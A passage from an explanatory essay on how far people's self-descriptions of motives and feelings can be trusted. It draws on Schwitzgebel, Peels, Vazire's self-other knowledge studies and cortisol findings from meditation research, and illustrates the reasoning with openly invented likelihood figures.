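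PNSE may make denials less informative. Participants at every location told Martin that everything felt fundamentally okay, whatever was happening in their lives. Someone who consults that feeling when asked about stress will probably give the same answer in a good week as in a terrible one.

### What the report is about

A person's self-descriptions can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. The man who phoned his mother to avoid her reproaches might have said any of these things about himself.

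| Subject | What he might say | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Present experience | "I'm dreading this call" | He feels dread now |
| Content of a motive | "I want to avoid being told off" | He is disposed to avoid it |
| Weight | "That's the main reason I ring" | He would ring much less if she never told him off |
| Cause | "I'm like this because she was strict" | He would mind less if she had been lenient |
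| Absence | "I don't mind being told off any more" | He wouldn't act to avoid it in any ordinary situation |

The man's reports nearer the top of the table should generally be more reliable, because he needs to know less about what he would do in other circumstances. The philosopher Rik Peels gives a related reason in *The empirical case against introspection* (2016), where he treats introspection as a source of beliefs only about one's current or very recent states. The man may introspect his dread, but he has to rely on memory and inference to say why he has phoned for the past ten years.

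The experiments broadly support this order. People can invent the content of a motive, as they did when they explained choices they hadn't made, but they are often right when a motive is noticeable and plausible. Their reports of how much weight they gave each factor were quite accurate when they judged imaginary homes, though the researchers had listed the possible factors for them. Their reports of causes were less accurate, as when students blamed a cold teacher's accent for their dislike of him.

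The order isn't strict. For example, a woman who has just compared 100 homes may know how much size matters to her better than she knows whether she is slightly bored.

The claim that a motive is gone belongs at the bottom because it covers situations the person hasn't met, whereas "I don't feel it" covers only the present. Suppose a man says on a quiet afternoon that he feels no resentment towards his brother. To use invented figures again, perhaps 95% of people whose resentment had gone would say this, and so would 80% of people whose resentment was dormant. His report would then favour absence by only about 1.2 to 1. If he says it just after his brother has interrupted him in front of guests, and only 30% of people with dormant resentment would still feel nothing, it favours absence by about 3 to 1.

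Even several calm responses of this kind wouldn't rule out automatic restraint.

### Schwitzgebel's case against introspection

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) notes that many philosophers and psychologists already doubt what people say about their motives. He argues that people also make large mistakes about what they are currently feeling, seeing and thinking, even when they are calm and paying attention.

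In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely tries to find out whether he is, finds no anger and says so. He believes he is usually wrong in such situations, and that his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

Another example is vision. Human eyes detect fine detail only in a central area about the size of a thumbnail held at arm's length, but most people he asks think they see a fairly wide area clearly at any moment, such as a square foot of a desk. People can check by looking straight ahead while slowly bringing a playing card in from the side, and they are often astonished at how close to the centre it must come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

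The card shows only what people can detect, and Schwitzgebel accepts that the brain might fill in the rest of the experience. So he also asks people to attend to the edges of their vision without looking there. Most of them then decide that their experience is much less clear than they had thought. At least one of their two judgments, the earlier or the later, must be badly wrong, so introspection has misled them.

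Experts don't agree about their experience either. At a 2002 summer seminar, philosophers of mind discussed, among other topics, whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the images and feelings that accompany it. At the end of the week, 17 said it does and eight disagreed. Unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about their own everyday experience.

The best reply to Schwitzgebel's argument is in *Introspective Insecurity*, by the philosopher Tim Bayne, who holds that introspection is secure about some things and insecure about others. A person can be unsure whether joy is located in the chest and still know that she has a bad toothache. Schwitzgebel himself grants that people can hardly go badly wrong about a vivid pain, or about the colour of a bright red object in front of them. He says it would be unfair to generalise from these easy cases, but it is equally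 unfair to generalise from the hard ones.

This reply works better for the edges of vision than for the dishes example, because "Am I angry?" is a simple question that people often need to answer. But Schwitzgebel's only evidence that he felt angry is his wife's reading of his face, and a person can look angry without feeling it. He doubts that this explains every apparently mistaken denial of an emotion. That seems right, but without another measure of what people feel, we can't tell how many it explains.

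Peels answers several experimental arguments against introspection. In one experiment, Anthony Marcel asked people to blink, press a button and say "yes" whenever they felt that a light had come on. Their blinks, button presses and spoken answers often disagreed on the same trial. In the first two blocks of trials, they said "yes" aloud on 55% of the trials with a light and 43% of those without one. When Marcel told them to guess instead, the figures were 80% and 25%. A spoken "yes" was therefore better evidence of a light when people guessed, because they were 3.2 times as likely to say it with a light as without one, compared with about 1.3 times when they reported their experience.

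Peels replies that the change in the light was very slight, so people's difficulty tells us little about ordinary introspection. He also suggests that a person's way of responding may alter what he experiences, so each answer could be accurate. The first reply is more convincing. The second would require someone who blinked "yes" but did not press the button to have had two conflicting experiences at once, and Marcel thinks it casts doubt on whether a single subject has the experiences.

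Even if both replies succeed, Peels defends only reports of how things seem. He lists acting for a particular reason as a separate category, and a defence of reports like "it looks red" doesn't extend to stated reasons like "I did it for the children".

### Sincerity and certainty

Proof that someone is sincere helps only if some of the false reports would have been lies. In the first version of the stress example, 30 of the 100 stressed people said "no stress". If 20 of them were lying, a perfect lie detector would rule out those 20 and leave 10 false denials and 95 true ones, so a person who sincerely denied stress would have about a 10% chance of being stressed. If all 30 meant what they said, the lie detector would find nothing, and the chance would stay at 24%. Proof of sincerity therefore helps a great deal in a job interview, where candidates may lie, but much less when the worry is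 that a person has misunderstood herself.

A person's certainty is evidence that their self-description is accurate only if people who are wrong tend to feel less sure. When people describe their motives, this is often not the case. People who explained choices they hadn't made sounded as confident as people explaining choices they had made, and Martin's participants could feel equally sure of incompatible beliefs at different locations.

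Schwitzgebel suspects that people are so confident about their own experience because nobody ever shows them that they are wrong. A driver who overestimates her parking skills will eventually scrape a wall, and may become less sure of herself. A woman who wrongly believes that she stays late at work out of loyalty may never get such clear evidence of her mistake. Her certainty would be better evidence of her motive if she had made many similar judgements before and found out which were right.

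### Checking a report

Suppose the man who says he no longer resents his brother is sincere and certain. Researchers could check his claim in several ways, but each could make him look resentful when he isn't.

| Check | Possible sign of resentment | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's ratings | His wife says he goes quiet when his brother rings | She remembers the old quarrel and expects him to |
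| Prediction before the act | He expects to enjoy his brother's party but leaves early | The party was dull |
| Changed incentives | He stops inviting his brother once their mother has moved away | The dinners were mostly for her |
| Guided interview | He recalls being pleased at his brother's bad news | The interviewer seemed to hope he would find something |
| Physiological measure | His pulse rises when he hears his brother's voice | He is worried about him |

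The checks can also miss real resentment. His wife may believe him because he has so often told her he is over it, and he may stay to the end of the party only because he said he would.

### What other people can judge

In *Who Knows What About a Person* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire tested a model of when people know themselves better than others know them. Its two main predictions were that people should judge their own traits better than others do when the traits are hard to observe, such as a tendency to worry, and worse when the traits are very desirable or undesirable.

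*Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2010) describes how Vazire tested 165 volunteers. They took an IQ test, joined a discussion group with no appointed leader, and gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. They also rated themselves and the others in their group on 40 traits. Vazire compared self-ratings with ratings by friends and strangers to see which best matched how the volunteers behaved and performed.

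| Trait | Whose ratings were more accurate |
|---|---|
| Anxiety, self-esteem | The person's own |
| Assertiveness, talkativeness | Neither the person's nor their friends' |
| Intelligence, creativity | Their friends' |

The anxiety result counts against very general pessimism about self-knowledge. Vazire explains in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that coders watched videos of the speeches for visible signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements. People's ratings of their own anxiety matched those signs better than their friends' ratings did. This is compatible with Schwitzgebel's story about the dishes, because someone can know he is generally calm and still miss an episode of anger.

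Vazire writes for the Association for Psychological Science that people's ratings of their own intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relationship to reality. Vanity doesn't explain this, because some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Friends and relatives often gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves, but they still rated the cleverest and most attractive people highest.

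None of these traits is a motive, and for many motives Vazire's two predictions conflict. Someone who says "I lent him the money because I care about him" is claiming a motive that others can't easily observe, which should make her the better judge of it, but the motive is also admirable, which should make other people better judges. The study doesn't show which matters more. A sensible compromise is to ask the lender what she felt when she offered the money, and to ask her friends whether she also lends to people who can't do anything for her in return.

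Other studies differ on how much outsiders know. According to W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues found that acquaintances predicted people's behaviour better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison. This was true even of feelings of being cheated by life, which one might expect people to know best themselves.

In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl compared people's everyday behaviour with ratings from themselves and from people close to them. Participants wore a device for four days that intermittently recorded the sounds around them. Overall, the two kinds of rating were about equally accurate. Participants were better at judging how much they argued, while the people close to them were better at judging how often participants went to class. In a later study, Beer and Vazire (2017) recorded 87 people over two days and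 found that both self-ratings and ratings by others were valid for most traits, though the effects were modest.

Friends' ratings have their own errors. A friend mostly sees someone in the settings they share, and much of what she believes about his motives may come from him. If he has told her for years that he volunteers to help others, her agreement adds little evidence that this is his motive. Her rating would be more useful if she had seen whether he still helped when his boss wasn't on the charity's committee.

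Disagreement from friends doesn't readily correct a self-model either. Vazire says that in her group's research, small doses of feedback have had little effect on people's views of themselves. So if a man sticks to his account of himself after his friends question it, that is weak evidence that he is right.

### Predictions, incentives and interviews

If a person predicts what he will do, he can't adjust his explanation to fit what he has already done. In the best design, he and a friend would each predict his behaviour in writing, without seeing the other's answer. If he says he would help his brother move house even on the day of a cup final, and the friend expects him to find an excuse, what he does will support one prediction over the other.

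People sometimes act to make their predictions come true, as some did after predicting that they would collect for charity. It would be safer to ask for a person's prediction weeks in advance, along with many other predictions, so that he is less likely to have it in mind when he acts. A correct prediction also need not confirm his explanation of his behaviour, since he could correctly predict that he will phone his mother every Sunday but be wrong about why.

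Changing the incentives is a better way to find out what keeps someone doing something. If researchers suspect that a man gives to charity for the praise, they can see whether he still gives when nobody will know. This can reveal a motive that he, his friends and an interviewer have all missed. The test is easy to get wrong, because anonymity removes both the praise and the thank-you letter that reminded him to give. Researchers can also check too soon. The man who phoned his mother took up to two months to stop after her reproaches ended, so a researcher who looked after one week might have concluded that the reproaches had never mattered.

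Guided interviews, like those that followed the swapped photographs, are more useful for finding out what happened at a particular moment than what caused it. They may also produce false memories if the interviewer keeps asking for more detail than the person has.

### Measuring the body

Physiological measures don't depend on what people believe about themselves, so they are attractive for checking claims of calm. Wright, Sanguinetti and colleagues (2023), in *Uniting Contemplative Theory and Scientific Investigation*, say that significant mismatches between meditators' reports and objective measurements, such as those of brain states, are holding back meditation research. Their paper is theoretical and has no new data, so it can't show how often such mismatches occur or whether the reports or the measurements are usually wrong.

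For Wright and colleagues, a mismatch between a meditator's report and a scan or hormone test may mean that the report is wrong or that the researchers measured the wrong thing. They propose a simple model of the mind, based on Buddhist teachings, that separates functions such as sensing, recognising objects, preparing to act and learning from the results. Each function involves many processes in the brain and body. A meditator who reports happiness is describing the combined result of many processes, while a scan or hormone test measures only a few of them.

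A true self-description can also seem false if the speaker uses a word in an unusual sense. Wright and colleagues use "stress" for what Buddhist texts call suffering, which they connect with threats to a person's sense of self. A meditator who uses the word this way could truthfully say she isn't stressed while her pulse is racing.

Studies of cortisol, a hormone that usually rises under stress, illustrate the problem. In a randomised trial, *Brief mindfulness-based training and mindfulness trait attenuate psychological stress in university students*, students who had mindfulness training reported significantly less anxiety and stress afterwards, while students who had painted instead did not. But the trial found no significant difference in cortisol between the groups, and it fell slightly more among the painters.

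The students may have reported less stress because they had learned what mindfulness was supposed to do. Or they may have felt better in a way that cortisol doesn't reflect. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could tell some students beforehand to expect mindfulness to help and tell others that nobody knows whether it will.

Different kinds of training may also affect reports and hormones differently. *Investigating differential effects of socio-emotional and mindfulness-based online interventions on mental health* describes an earlier project that measured people's cortisol during a stressful test. Training in emotional and social skills, with daily exercises in pairs, reliably reduced the cortisol response, but mindfulness training alone did not.

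Bodily measures can disagree with each other as well. *Perceived stress and salivary biomarkers in educators* describes an eight-week study of mantra meditation in which participants had lower blood pressure and felt less stressed, but their cortisol didn't differ from that of the comparison group. The paper also covers a meta-analysis which found that mindfulness practices did lower cortisol. In the mantra study, whether the body seemed to confirm the participants' reports depended on whether a researcher measured blood pressure or cortisol.

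Physiological measures such as cortisol and pulse are even less direct evidence of a motive. Cortisol varies with the time of day and rises with exercise, and a fast pulse can come from anger, desire or running. Physiology can show that a man's body changed when he heard his brother's voice, but researchers need to know what he does next to tell whether he wants to hurt his brother or protect him.

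Combining checks helps most when they have different weaknesses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that when a man's brother calls, his wife would notice him going quiet 60% of the time if he resented his brother and 20% of the time if he didn't. His pulse would jump 50% of the time if he resented his brother and 25% of the time if he didn't. The silence favours resentment by 3 to 1 and the pulse by 2 to 1, so together they favour it by 6 to 1, provided that their errors are independent. If the calls always bring news of their father's illness, worry could explain both signs, and together they would be much weaker evidence of resentment. His behaviour when his brother calls with good news would then be a more useful check.
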